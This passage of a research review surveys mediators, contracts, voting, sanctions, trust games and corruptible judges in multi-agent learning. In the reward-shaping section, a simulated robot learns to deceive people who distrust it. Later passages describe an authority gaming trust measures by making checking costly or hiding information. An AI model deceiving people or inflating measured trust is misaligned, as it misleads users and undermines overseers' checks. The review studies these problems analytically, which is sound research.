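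The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60 per cent of the time and sacrificed B the other 40 per cent. Both agents delegated at least 98 per cent of the time. On these figures, A averages about 3.2 and B about 1.2 when both delegate. The mixture with the highest total payoff that B would accept sacrifices B half the time, which would leave it with exactly its outside payoff of 1. So a mediator that maximises welfare may have a reason to reduce the worst-off agent's payoff to what it would get outside.

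The constraint on outsiders matters when there are more than two agents. In a public goods game with three agents, each can keep one unit or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each agent gains 1. If only two contribute, each of them gains 1/3, while the third gains 4/3. A naive mediator contributes on behalf of any coalition of two, so the third agent prefers to stay out.

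The best response to this is for a coalition of two to contribute only 75 per cent of the time. An outsider then gains 1, the same as it would by joining. The constrained mediator learned a similar probability, 77 per cent. The table gives the agents' average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
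| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

In a ten-turn version of the game, the length of the commitment window affected rewards more than the constraints did. When three agents could decide every turn whether to commit, rewards reached 0.145 with the naive mediator and 0.478 with the constrained one. When they had to decide once for the whole game, rewards reached 0.963 and 0.986.

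These are small games, chosen because the best outcome is obvious, and Ivanov and colleagues do not compare their mediator with other methods. They also stress that the lower payoff for outsiders is not punishment, since members merely cooperate less when the coalition is incomplete. This is reasonable in the three-agent game, where an outsider still gains 1, compared with nothing if there were no mediator. But the payoffs for joining and staying out both depend on the mediator, so a harsher mediator could meet the same constraint by lowering the payoff for refusing. A comparison with what the agent would get without a mediator protects it much better.

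### The Pareto mediator

McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, build a comparison of this kind into the mediator itself. Each agent submits an action $s_i$ and says whether it delegates. If at least two agents delegate, the mediator looks for new actions for the delegating group $D$ that solve

$$\max_{s'} \sum_{i\in D} u_i(s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(s') \ge u_i(s) \ \text{for every } i \in D$$

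Here $u_i(s)$ is the payoff agent $i$ would have received if every agent had carried out the actions it submitted. The mediator does not change the other agents' actions.

If both agents in our prisoner's dilemma submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator can replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation, because each then gets 3 instead of 1. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator changes nothing, because no other outcome gives the defector at least 5. An agent can therefore delegate without risking exploitation. McAleer and colleagues prove that delegating is never worse than not delegating in any two-player game, provided the mediator knows the payoffs.

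They acknowledge that this can fail with more players. In the three-agent public goods game, for example, suppose all three agents submit "keep" and two of them delegate. The mediator contributes for both, since each then gains 1/3 instead of nothing. The outsider gains 4/3, more than the 1 it would gain by delegating. The guarantee protects members from being worse off than if nobody had delegated, but it does not stop outsiders from free-riding on them.

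The alternative is a *punishing mediator*, which uses its members to hurt anyone who refuses to join. If everyone is already a member, nobody wants to leave. But agents that are still learning rarely all join at once, and until they do, punishing others lowers the members' own rewards. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, the game of waste and apples described earlier, agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. The worse-off agent got much less reward with the punishing mediator than with no mediator.

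### Fair leaders without a way out

An authority can also treat agents well when they cannot refuse it. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games in which one agent leads at each step and the others respond. Their mediator only decides who leads, and the paper describes no way for an agent to opt out. In the experiments, the mediator's objective is to maximize the worst-off agent's total reward.

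In their version of Chicken, a leader that goes straight gets 7 and its follower gets 2, while a leader that brakes gives both of them 6. Over four steps, two agents get 18 each if they take turns going straight, but 24 each if the leader always brakes. The mediator tracks how much each agent has received and can reward fair leaders by choosing them again. This incentive disappears at the last step, when there is no future leadership to lose, so the mediator threatens to transfer rewards between the agents at the end of the game if the last leader acts unfairly.

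With this mediator, the worst-off agent did as well as possible in Chicken and nearly as well as possible in a prisoner's dilemma, with two or four agents. Agents that voted for their own leaders did worse because they often failed to agree. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also prove that learning converges to the fairest policies, but only if the agents and the mediator know the environment completely, leading is always an advantage, and each agent has a single best way to earn future leadership in every state.

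A right to refuse could make these results less fair, because participation constraints protect whatever position an agent starts from, including an unfair advantage. In Chicken, for example, an agent that would lead at every step without a mediator could go straight each time and get 28. It would therefore refuse a mediator that offered it 24, leaving the other agent with 8.

### Contracts that any agent can veto

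Agents may be able to write the terms themselves. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract, which takes effect only if every agent accepts it. A contract sets how much reward the agents transfer to each other for each combination of state and actions, and may include a payment on signing. The transfers always add up to zero. Agents can still take any action, but the contract changes what they earn from it.

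In our prisoner's dilemma, an agent could propose that anyone who defects against a cooperator gives the cooperator 2.5 of its reward. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2.5 instead of 5, and cooperating against a defector yields 2.5 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. Both agents get 3 with this agreement and 1 without it, so both have a reason to accept.

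The main theorem concerns *subgame-perfect equilibria*, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy from any state onwards. It states that every such equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises the agents' total reward, if three conditions hold:

- Every agent observes the complete state of the game.
- A single agent proposes, and the others can only accept or reject.
- The available contracts include every pattern of transfers up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. If $R_{\max}$ is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, this means transfers of up to 50.

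Much simpler contracts are enough if the next state always reveals which agent departed from the agreed plan. The result can fail with two or more proposers, because an agent may use its own proposal to improve what it would get by rejecting another agent's.

The proof also shows that the proposer can take the whole gain from the contract, leaving every other agent indifferent between accepting and refusing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could add a signing fee of 2, payable to itself. It would then end up with 5 and the other agent with 1, although both signed voluntarily and the total is as high as it can be. Christoffersen and colleagues recognise that this is unfair and suggest limiting the size of transfers, which may reduce total welfare.

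Their experiments include Cleanup with two, four and eight agents. A contract pays an agent up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it clears, and the other agents split the cost equally. Standard reinforcement learning struggled to find good contracts with four or eight agents, probably because the agents had not yet learned how to respond to a contract, so they could not judge its value.

A modified method, MOCA, first trains the agents under randomly chosen contracts. It then fixes their behaviour under each contract and trains them to propose and accept contracts. In Cleanup, agents trained with MOCA earned more total reward than selfish agents without contracts, and at least as much as a single program trained to control all the agents. However, the researchers designed the type of contract by hand. In the second phase, acceptance depended on only two randomly selected agents besides the proposer,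 so training with eight agents did not strictly test unanimous consent.

Christoffersen and colleagues build enforcement into the rewards, so an agent cannot break a contract it has signed. Outside a simulation, someone would have to observe the agents' actions and collect payments from unwilling ones. With formal contracts, agents therefore don't need to trust a central party to set the terms, but they still need to trust it to enforce them.

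### When people vote on the rules

People who vote on an authority usually have less power than a party to a contract, since they can be outvoted. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI system to win such votes. Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. Each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Each player decided how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a redistribution rule divided it.

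The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win as many simulated votes as possible. New participants played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
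|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 513 of 776 (66.2%) |
| Libertarian | By amount contributed | 450 of 740 (60.8%) |
| Liberal egalitarian | By share of own coins contributed | 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) |
| AI rule trained on self-interested simulated players | Mostly to the poorer players when coins were unequal | 421 of 736 (57.2%) |

All four majorities were statistically significant. The paper reports 2,508 participants for the first three comparisons, though its vote counts add up to 3,260. Voters showed no reliable preference between the AI's rule and the liberal egalitarian one when starting amounts were most unequal. The AI's rule broadly followed liberal egalitarian principles, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

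*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), the preprint of the same study, also compares the AI with human referees. The researchers trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Of 244 new players, 63.3 per cent preferred the AI's rule to the human referees. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) has since reviewed this kind of work but did not replicate the study.

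Participants could not reject both rules. If three of the four players voted for a rule, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing under it, whatever the fourth thought. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system trained to win votes could serve a majority at a minority's expense.

The rule trained on self-interested players shows how this might happen. When starting amounts were unequal, it neglected the richest player, who had only one vote in four. The richest player responded by contributing less, which hurt everyone, including the players the rule was meant to favour. The richest player was protected by its control over coins the others needed, not by its vote. A minority that contributes little to the common fund would not have this protection.

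### Elected sanctioners

People may also choose who has the power to punish. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let group members transfer their punishment power to one another. Punishment between peers failed to stop free riding, but groups sustained cooperation when members could transfer this power voluntarily. Cooperators who did not punish gave their power to members willing to use it for the group.

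How an authority gains its power also seems to matter. *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a study of collective punishment, cites a meta-analysis in which punishment by a central authority was less effective than punishment by peers. It adds that punishment by the authority is the more effective of the two when group members elect the authority.

Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman examined the effect of election more directly, in an experiment comparing elected sanctioners with randomly chosen ones. Both groups had a central sanctioner, so centralisation alone can't explain any difference between them. A difference could arise because voters choose people who punish more sensibly, or because they respond better to the same punishment from someone they elected. Only better punishment would be evidence that election produces more trustworthy authorities, because a greater willingness to obey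 would increase compliance even if the elected sanctioner were no better than one chosen at random.

How an authority is paid may matter as much as how it is chosen. According to the review *Punishment*, Beekman and colleagues found in Liberia that punishment by leaders increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, and not when they profited from punishing. This fits the earlier example of an authority that profits from the defections it fines, and electing that authority would not change its incentive.

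### What can we infer from consent?

An agent's consent doesn't show that the authority is trustworthy. Agents may accept because refusing would be worse, as when a contract's proposer takes all the gains. Under majority rule, some of them may not have accepted at all. Three agents could vote to take 3 from a fourth and share it equally, and the 75 per cent majority wouldn't show how the fourth was treated. Giving every agent a veto prevents this, but also lets one agent block an agreement that would help all the others.

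An agent can also consent because it is mistaken about what joining is worth. If an authority starts charging a fee that makes joining worse than staying out, the Q-learner described earlier keeps joining voluntarily until its estimates catch up. This works like the free-fall contract, except that the agent could refuse but does so too late.

Being able to refuse can protect agents even if their consent proves nothing about the authority. McAleer and colleagues tested this with a simulated restaurant-booking platform that estimated people's tastes from Yelp reviews. In one version, the platform could not observe most of what made a restaurant attractive to a particular person. A central planner that assigned everyone a table often sent people to restaurants they did not want. The Pareto mediator used the same poor estimates, so it could no longer guarantee that it would leave no member worse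 off. But people could decline its help, and total welfare was much higher than under the central planner and also higher than with no mediator.

The mediator in this test was mistaken about people's tastes, but it wasn't trying to exploit them. People could learn from repeated bookings whether delegating was worth it, and those who declined still chose their own restaurant. Refusal would have protected them less if they had been committed to the platform for a year, or if the platform had filled their preferred restaurants to punish them for declining.

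## How is trust learned, and can an authority be rewarded for earning it?

People could learn whether to rely on the booking platform by using it repeatedly. The *trust game* reduces this kind of learning to one decision on each side. A *trustor* can keep or invest one coin. If it invests, a *trustee* receives three coins and either returns half of them or keeps them all. Each payoff pair lists the trustor's payoff first.

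| | Trustee repays | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor invests | 1.5, 1.5 | 0, 3 |
| Trustor keeps the coin | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

A trustee that expects no further dealings earns the most by keeping everything. A trustor that foresees this keeps its money, even though both would gain if it invested and the trustee repaid it. In laboratory experiments, however, people acting as trustors invest about half their money on average, and trustees return about 37 per cent of what they receive.

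### Memory and foresight

In *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), two Q-learners played this game repeatedly and swapped roles after each round. Each learner saw what both had done in the previous round. Investment and repayment became common only when the learners had both a low learning rate, which preserves old experience, and a high discount factor, which gives weight to future rewards.

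With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, trust collapsed and then recovered. Trustees learned that they earned more by keeping the coins than by returning them, and trustors stopped investing. After about 100 rounds, trustees that kept everything were no longer receiving any coins, and they began to repay. Trustors then learned to invest after a repayment and hold back after a betrayal, which made repaying even more valuable.

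Foresight matters for the same reason as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the trustor never invests again after a betrayal, a trustee that keeps everything gets 3 once, while one that always repays gets 1.5 per round. Repaying is better if the discount factor is above one half. The discounted total from repaying is 15 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 1.67 at 0.1.

Memory matters because a learner with a learning rate of 0.9 bases its estimates almost entirely on its latest result, so it forgets that betrayal was followed by a long stretch without investment. Random mistakes also damage trust, which fell steadily as the learners explored more.

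The terms also have to suit both sides. If the investment triples, the trustor loses money unless it gets back at least a third of the total. Trust and repayment were most common when the trustee could keep at least half, and they largely disappeared when it had to return more than about 80 per cent. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* reports that memory and foresight also favour cooperation between Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma. *Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) also finds, through mathematical analysis and simulations, that reinforcement learners can come to trust.

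The trustee here is also a learner, which explains why these results differ from the earlier calculation about reputation, where slow learners gave an authority less reason to keep paying. The trustee has to discover over many rounds that betrayal reduces future investment, and a low learning rate helps it do so. An authority that already knows how its agents learn doesn't have to discover this, and can exploit their slowness instead.

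The model also makes lost trust unusually easy to regain. The trustee chooses between repaying and keeping even in rounds when it receives nothing, and the trustor sees that choice, so the trustee can show goodwill without giving anything up. An authority that insures stag hunters cannot do this, because nobody finds out whether it would pay out while everyone hunts hare.

### An authority of unknown character

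*Can Centralized Sanctioning Promote Trust in Social Dilemmas?* (Wang and Ng, 2015) adds a central authority to the trust game as a third player with its own interests. The authority gains if the trustor invests and the trustee repays. If the trustee betrays the trustor, the authority can punish it, but doing so lowers the authority's own payoff. Some authorities always punish, while *opportunistic* ones punish only when they expect to benefit later. Some trustees like to repay, while others are selfish. Authorities and trustees know their own type but nobody else's.

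The game lasts two rounds. If everyone knew that the authority was opportunistic, it would never punish. It would have no reason to punish in the last round because no round follows, so punishing in the first round would gain it nothing, and a selfish trustee would have no punishment to fear.

Uncertainty changes this. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the other players assign to the authority being the type that always punishes. Let $T$ be what a trustee gets by keeping everything, $R$ what it gets by repaying, and $\psi$ the size of the punishment. In the last round, a selfish trustee repays only if

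$$\pi > \frac{T-R}{\psi}$$

In the coin game, $T - R$ is 1.5. A punishment of 2.5 therefore deters the trustee only if $\pi$ is above 0.6.

In the first round, $\pi$ only has to exceed the square of this threshold, 0.36. An opportunistic authority now has a reason to punish, because punishing makes it look more like the type that always does. Suppose $\pi$ is 0.4. If opportunistic authorities always punished in the first round, punishment would reveal nothing and $\pi$ would stay at 0.4, too low to deter anyone in the last round, so they would gain nothing by punishing. In equilibrium, they punish with probability 4/9. A trustee that betrays in the first round therefore faces punishment with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \times 4/9$, or two-thirds, which is enough to deter it. If it betrays anyway and the authority punishes it, $\pi$ rises to exactly 0.6.

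Wang and Ng suggest that even slight uncertainty about the authority's type might greatly increase trust. This depends heavily on the size of the punishment. The first-round threshold of 0.36 is more than slight uncertainty, but it would fall to 0.01 with a punishment of 15. The model also leaves out mistaken punishments, which would make harsh authorities much less attractive.

An opportunistic authority in this model may protect trustors well for a while, but only to preserve its own future gains. A trustor can correctly believe in the first round that somebody will punish betrayal, even if the authority has no lasting disposition to punish. Wang and Ng did not test the model, and its players update $\pi$ by exact probability calculations, which a plain Q-learner cannot do.

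### An organisation that needs people's trust

In the simulations by Balepur and colleagues, where a household's trust $\tau$ is its probability of accepting a service, trust changes after each round as follows:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.5\,\tau + 0.5\,\big[0.8\,u + 0.2\,(1-G)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the average quality of the services the household has received, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $G$ is the Gini index of inequality among the household and its neighbours. If a household with a trust of 0.6 has received an average quality of 0.1 and sees a Gini index of 0.3, its trust falls to 0.41. It is then more likely to refuse the next service, and if it refuses, it gets no benefit that could restore its trust.

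The community has 15 households in a network, and the organisation offers services for 25 rounds. The quality of all the services in a round can add up to at most 1. A reinforcement learner decides how to divide them, and its reward is

$$(1-c)\left(\tfrac12 \times \text{average quality} + \tfrac12 \times \text{share of households served}\right) + c \times \text{unspent budget}$$

where $c$ is the hidden parameter for how willing the organisation is to sacrifice quality to save resources. Trust doesn't appear in the reward. It matters to the organisation only because a refused service helps nobody and so earns nothing.

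Balepur and colleagues compared three versions of the learner. A *trust-unaware* version ignores trust. A *trust-aware* version is given each household's initial trust and the rule for how trust changes. A *learned-trust* version is given the rule but estimates the level of trust from who accepts and who refuses. They ran each version five times for every combination of five values of $c$ and seven average levels of initial trust.

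When $c$ was at least 0.75, the trust-aware and trust-unaware versions both scored well by offering almost nothing, and the community lost trust. When $c$ was at most 0.25, the organisation served many more households, and it did markedly better when average initial trust was 0.67 than when it was 0.5.

Knowing about trust made the clearest difference to the organisation when $c$ was 0.5. When average initial trust was below 0.67, the trust-aware organisation scored higher than the trust-unaware one, but fairness and trust in the community did not improve. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the organisation used the information to skip households that were likely to refuse. When initial trust was higher, fairness and trust improved but the organisation's score fell.

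The learned-trust version was better for the community than the trust-unaware one in most cases, but again worse for the organisation. It avoided policies that served only one or two households. Balepur and colleagues think its cautious estimates of trust led to less extreme allocations. The published algorithm also adds equal amounts to its counts of acceptances and refusals after every round, which pulls each estimate towards one half and may explain some of this caution.

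In another experiment, an outside body imposed a quota. It lowered the organisation's score when fewer than half the households received a noticeable service, and the deduction grew with the number left out. The deduction was 0.4 when 3 of the 15 households received one. The quota helped both the organisation and the community when $c$ was 0.25. When $c$ was 0.5, fairness and trust rose while the organisation's score fell. At higher values of $c$, the organisation provided a few more services but distributed them unfairly, so fairness and trust fell along with its score.

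The researchers simulated the households, their networks and their initial trust, and chose the weights in the trust formula. They know of no dataset that records people's trust in an organisation along with their social network and the services they receive. The study therefore shows what might happen if people formed trust this way, but not whether they do.

The chosen numbers also strongly affect what trust means in the experiment. If the organisation divides its whole budget equally, each household gets a quality of 1/15, and the formula brings its trust to about 0.25 regardless of the starting value. A household with no neighbours always sees perfect fairness, so even if it receives nothing, its trust settles at 0.2. Service has four times the weight of fairness in the formula, but the budget is so small that trust mostly reflects local equality.

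Trust may also be easier to lose than to gain. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for agents with partly conflicting interests, one agent's trust in another falls three times faster after defection than it rises after cooperation. The ratio comes from research on human relationships. Under such a rule, an authority that treated agents well and badly in alternate rounds would eventually lose much of their trust.

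### Learning what the sanctions are for

In these models, the researchers programmed trust into the agents as a number. Agents can also learn which behaviour a group approves of from other agents' sanctions. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a *classifier*, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what another agent is doing. The classifiers learned from a public record of who had punished whom, and in what situation. Each agent received an intrinsic reward for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicted the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

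One test was a game in which agents grow berries of three colours. Berries grow faster when one colour dominates, so the agents do best to agree on a colour, but half of them prefer red and half prefer green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each is tempted to leave the planting to others. Agents can punish one another with a beam, and each agent takes on the colour it last planted, which makes free-riders easy to recognise.

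Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers collected more reward than groups of ordinary learners, and their most common colour made up more than half of the berries on average. The improvement came from punishing different behaviour, since they did not punish less often. In a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, groups with classifiers were also better at agreeing on which kind to clear.

The method worked less well if agents learned only from punishments they had seen themselves. It also required stopping the classifiers' training at a fixed point. In Cleanup, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well early on and then deteriorated. A possible reason is that once an effective norm stops agents from misbehaving, the classifiers get no new examples of misbehaviour followed by punishment and forget the connection.

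These sanctions come from other agents, not a central authority. *Altared Environments*, a preliminary paper, adds something closer to an official announcement. In its 16-agent version of the berry game, an *altar* in the middle of the map displays the approved colour. An agent gains 10 points after costs for punishing someone who isn't planting that colour, and loses 10 for punishing someone who is. The target loses 10 in either case.

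The experiment compared this with a hidden rule, where the same rewards applied but there was no altar, and with free sanctioning, where agents neither gained nor lost reward by punishing. Agents with the altar collected the most reward, even after the researchers removed the gains and losses from punishing others. Red made up more than 95 per cent of the berries under both the hidden rule and the altar. But agents with the altar kept punishing free-riders correctly, while agents under the hidden rule gradually stopped punishing anyone.

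However, the altar always displayed red, so the agents never needed to read it. They could have learned that they were rewarded for punishing non-red agents, without connecting this to the colour on display. A better test would be to change the colour after training and see whether the agents changed which behaviour they punished.

Even an agent that read the altar perfectly would only be predicting sanctions, not trusting their source. A shopkeeper who pays protection money can accurately predict what will happen if the payments stop. In some runs by Vinitsky and colleagues, the group settled on planting blue berries, which no agent preferred to red or green. The agents could predict the punishments that kept blue in place, but had no reason to think the norm served them.

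Trust is involved when an agent relies on the source and could lose by doing so. In the altar game, an agent that punishes a free-rider loses 10 and relies on receiving 20 in return. If an authority stopped giving the 20 but left the altar in place, agents that kept following it would lose 10 for each correct punishment. Similarly, an authority could change the displayed colour without changing the behaviour it rewards. Neither experiment includes a source that can mislead its followers, so neither tests whether agents would notice one.

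### Paying a robot to earn trust

An authority that learns by reinforcement has its own reward, and a designer could add a bonus for being trusted. In the closest available test, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) simulates one robot and one person searching a series of sites for threats. At each site, the robot advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear.

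Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, represent the person's good and bad experience of the robot. Correct advice adds $w_s$ to $\alpha$, wrong advice adds $w_f$ to $\beta$, and the person's expected trust is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The person follows the advice with a probability equal to this trust, and otherwise does the opposite.

Without a bonus for trust, the robot's best policy was to deceive people who distrusted it. For example, when trust is 0.2 and the robot thinks a site is almost certainly safe, a person it honestly advises against the gear will probably put it on and waste time. If it recommends the gear instead, there is an 80 per cent chance that the person will leave it off. The robot deceived people even though it had the same task reward as they did, which shows that good intentions aren't enough to make an authority honest.

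The bonus is potential-based, with a potential of $\Phi = k\alpha$. Ordinarily, the designer would set the potential of the final state to zero so that the shaping rewards cancel out. Guo and colleagues leave it in place, so after $N$ sites the robot keeps a discounted reward of $\gamma^N k\alpha_{N+1}$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the task alone and $\pi'$ the best policy once the bonus is included. The task reward that the robot gives up is then at most

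$$\gamma^N\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\Phi(s_{N+1})]\Big)$$

because a robot that maximises the total never sacrifices more task reward than it gains in bonus. Good advice at every site raises $\alpha$ by $Nw_s$, and bad advice at every site leaves it unchanged. The designer can therefore limit the loss to any chosen amount $\epsilon$ by setting

$$k = \frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^N N w_s}$$

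With ten sites and an $\epsilon$ of 30, each piece of correct advice is worth a bonus of 3, discounted to the start.

In the simulation, the robot without a bonus reversed its advice once trust fell below about one half. With $\epsilon = 30$, the robot gave honest advice over a wider range of trust levels, and with $\epsilon = 300$ it was honest in most cases. The loss of task reward stayed within the limit each time.

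Strangely, with an $\epsilon$ of 300, the robot's expected total reward was higher when it started with a person who distrusted it. Guo and colleagues suggest that the bonus dominated the task reward, and that the robot could earn more of the bonus when trust started low. The formula also contributes, because the shaping rewards subtract the starting potential, $k\alpha_1$, which is larger for a person who has had more good experiences with the robot.

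This doesn't give the robot a reason to destroy trust that it already has. Wrong advice never lowers $\alpha$, so the robot can't earn the same bonus twice by losing trust and rebuilding it. But if a designer rewarded every increase in measured trust and deducted nothing for decreases, the robot could let trust fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and collect a reward for raising it again, much like the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. A robot with the original bonus might also prefer people who distrusted it, if it could choose its partners.

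### What should the authority's reward measure?

The bonus made the robot more honest because rewarding it for trust in this model was the same as rewarding it for correct advice. Trust depends on the robot's past conduct, since the person finds out at every site whether the advice was correct. The potential depends only on $\alpha$, which rises only when the advice was correct.

Agents often can't see this much of what an authority does. The authority described earlier, which owed four agents 30 each but paid them 24, could keep their full trust as long as they never compared earnings. If it were rewarded for their trust, it would have no reason to pay each agent the remaining 6, and it would have an incentive to stop them from comparing earnings.

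An authority can score well on each measure of trust without earning it. Under the formula used by Balepur and colleagues, the organisation could give its whole budget to one group of households and nothing to a second group that has no contact with the first, and each household would still see perfect equality among its neighbours. If trust is measured by how many agents accept the authority's terms, the authority can raise that number by making refusal worse for them.

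Some researchers measure trust by how rarely one party checks on another. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to AI developers and their users. Suppose a developer earns 4 per round from a user, making the system safe costs 1 per round, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.5. If the user never checks, the developer earns 3 per round with a safe system and 3.5 with an unsafe one. A user who always checks abandons an unsafe system after one round, so the developer averages 0.35 per round over ten rounds. But once most developers build safe systems, users save money by not checking, and unsafe systems again become the more profitable choice.

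Bashir and colleagues find that safe systems become widely used when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety and checking is cheap enough for users to do at least occasionally. An authority rewarded when checking declined would have a reason to make checking expensive, which would remove the second condition. Measured trust could then rise even if the authority was behaving worse.

Rewarding an authority for measured trust therefore makes it trustworthy only to the extent that trust depends on how it behaves. Otherwise, the reward encourages it only to appear trustworthy. Suppose an authority owes a lone stag hunter a promised payment of 4 and receives a bonus of 1 per round for each unit of trust. If failing to pay lowers trust by 0.1 for the next 20 rounds, the authority loses 2 in bonuses but saves 4. Tripling the bonus would make it pay, but wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the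 authority would still not pay in the last few rounds or when the hunter couldn't tell that it had broken its promise.

Rewarding the conduct that agents rely on would be better. The designer could subtract 5 from the authority's score each time it promised 4 and did not deliver, whether or not the agent noticed. This would make the authority reliable but not necessarily good for the agents, so its score should also depend on how much better off each agent is with the authority than without it. Measures of conduct can also be badly chosen. The quota counted households served, and when the organisation cared mostly about saving resources, it raised the count unfairly.

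Trust could still be part of the reward if the aim is to make it accurate rather than as high as possible. Guo and colleagues show how to shape a robot's reward so that trust moves towards a target. For an authority that keeps 70 per cent of its promises, the target could be 0.7, so it would gain nothing from being trusted more than it deserved. But an authority that keeps 10 per cent of its promises and is trusted accordingly would also meet its target, so rewarding accurate trust can only supplement a reward for conduct.

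The designer also needs a record of promises and payments that doesn't come from the authority, and that record may be incomplete. If only one broken promise in five appears in it, a deduction of 5 costs the authority an average of 1 each time it withholds a payment of 4. The deduction would have to exceed 20 to make paying worthwhile.

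## Who checks the authority?

Somebody has to keep a record of what an authority promised and paid, and that record keeper could make mistakes or sell favourable entries. A second record keeper could check the first, but would need checking too. Running an institution honestly is a form of cooperation, so whatever makes cooperation hard for the agents may also make it hard for the institution's members.

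### Taxes, audits and bribes

*Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) studies an institution that only judges whether each agent is "good" or "bad" and announces the verdict. It can't pay or fine anyone. Agents meet in pairs, and one of them can give the other a benefit $b$ at a smaller cost $c$ to itself. *Discriminators* help only agents judged good, and *defectors* never help. The agents copy strategies that earn more than their own rather than learning by reinforcement.

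An agent earns a good reputation by helping an agent with a good reputation or refusing one with a bad reputation, and a bad reputation otherwise. This rule fails if agents rely on private opinions, because a refusal that seems justified to the agent making it may seem wrong to an observer with a different view of the recipient. In the model, every agent ends up with a good reputation among half the population whatever it does, so defectors do better and payoffs fall to zero. A public verdict on each agent's reputation removes the disagreement.

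Suppose a single judge gives the wrong verdict with probability $u$. In a population of discriminators, each agent then has a good name a fraction $1-u$ of the time. Without the judge, agents would earn nothing, so the highest tax they would rationally pay is everything they earn with one:

$$\mathcal{T} = (b-c)(1-u)$$

If $b$ is 3, $c$ is 1 and $u$ is 0.1, the maximum tax $\mathcal{T}$ is 1.8 per round. Like the highest membership fee in the earlier example, a tax this high would leave agents no better off than without the institution. So suppose the tax is only a fraction $r = 0.2$ of the maximum, or 0.36. Each agent keeps 1.44, and with $N = 100$ agents, the judge's salary is $s = Nr\mathcal{T} = 36$ per round.

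Some agents may try to keep a good reputation without paying. The judge can deter them by giving a bad reputation to any evader it catches, since other agents then refuse to help the evader and save the cost of helping. Kessinger and Plotkin prove that, for evaders who otherwise behave as discriminators, catching them with a probability above $r$, here 20 per cent, is enough.

The judge may also sell good names. Suppose audits catch a corrupt judge with probability $\beta$ per round, and the judge then loses the salary. Taking a bribe is worthwhile only if the bribe exceeds the expected loss, $\beta s$. A defector that pays this amount every round always has a good name, so it receives $b$ while helping nobody and paying no tax. Honest agents do better than this defector if

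$$(1-r)\mathcal{T} > b - \beta N r\mathcal{T}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \beta > \frac{b-(1-r)\mathcal{T}}{Nr\mathcal{T}}$$

With these numbers, $\beta$ has to exceed 4.3 per cent. At 5 per cent, the bribe is 1.8 and the defector keeps 1.2, which is less than the honest agent's 1.44. At 4 per cent, the bribe is 1.44 and the defector keeps 1.56, so bribery spreads.

Halving the tax would halve the judge's salary and make the judge cheaper to bribe, so the audits would have to catch corruption 7.7 per cent of the time. Kessinger and Plotkin point out that groups which already share information about reputations have less to gain from a central judge, so they would pay less tax for one, leaving the judge more vulnerable to corruption.

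Catching more tax evaders can also help corrupt agents. Some defectors might bribe the judge only after being caught evading the tax. If $\beta$ is 5 per cent, raising the chance of catching evaders from 20 to 80 per cent raises such a defector's payoff from 0.67 to 1.07, because each time it is caught, it can buy a good reputation that it often wouldn't have otherwise. It still earns less than an honest agent, but the gap narrows because the agents are policed more strictly while the judge is not.

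The calculation counts only one round of lost salary. Kessinger and Plotkin say that looking further ahead would not affect the argument, but it would if the judge lost the job for good. By the same reasoning, a judge who took bribes every round and had a discount factor of 0.9 would then want ten times as much in bribes. Rarer audits could therefore be enough when judges have long careers.

The more serious limitation is that the model works out the price of an honest judge by assuming that audits take place and that the auditor is honest. It leaves out who carries out the audits, who pays for them and whether anyone could bribe the auditor. If a judge could buy the auditor's silence for less than the judge's own bribe was worth, $\beta$ would in effect be zero.

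### Why the chain of guardians might end

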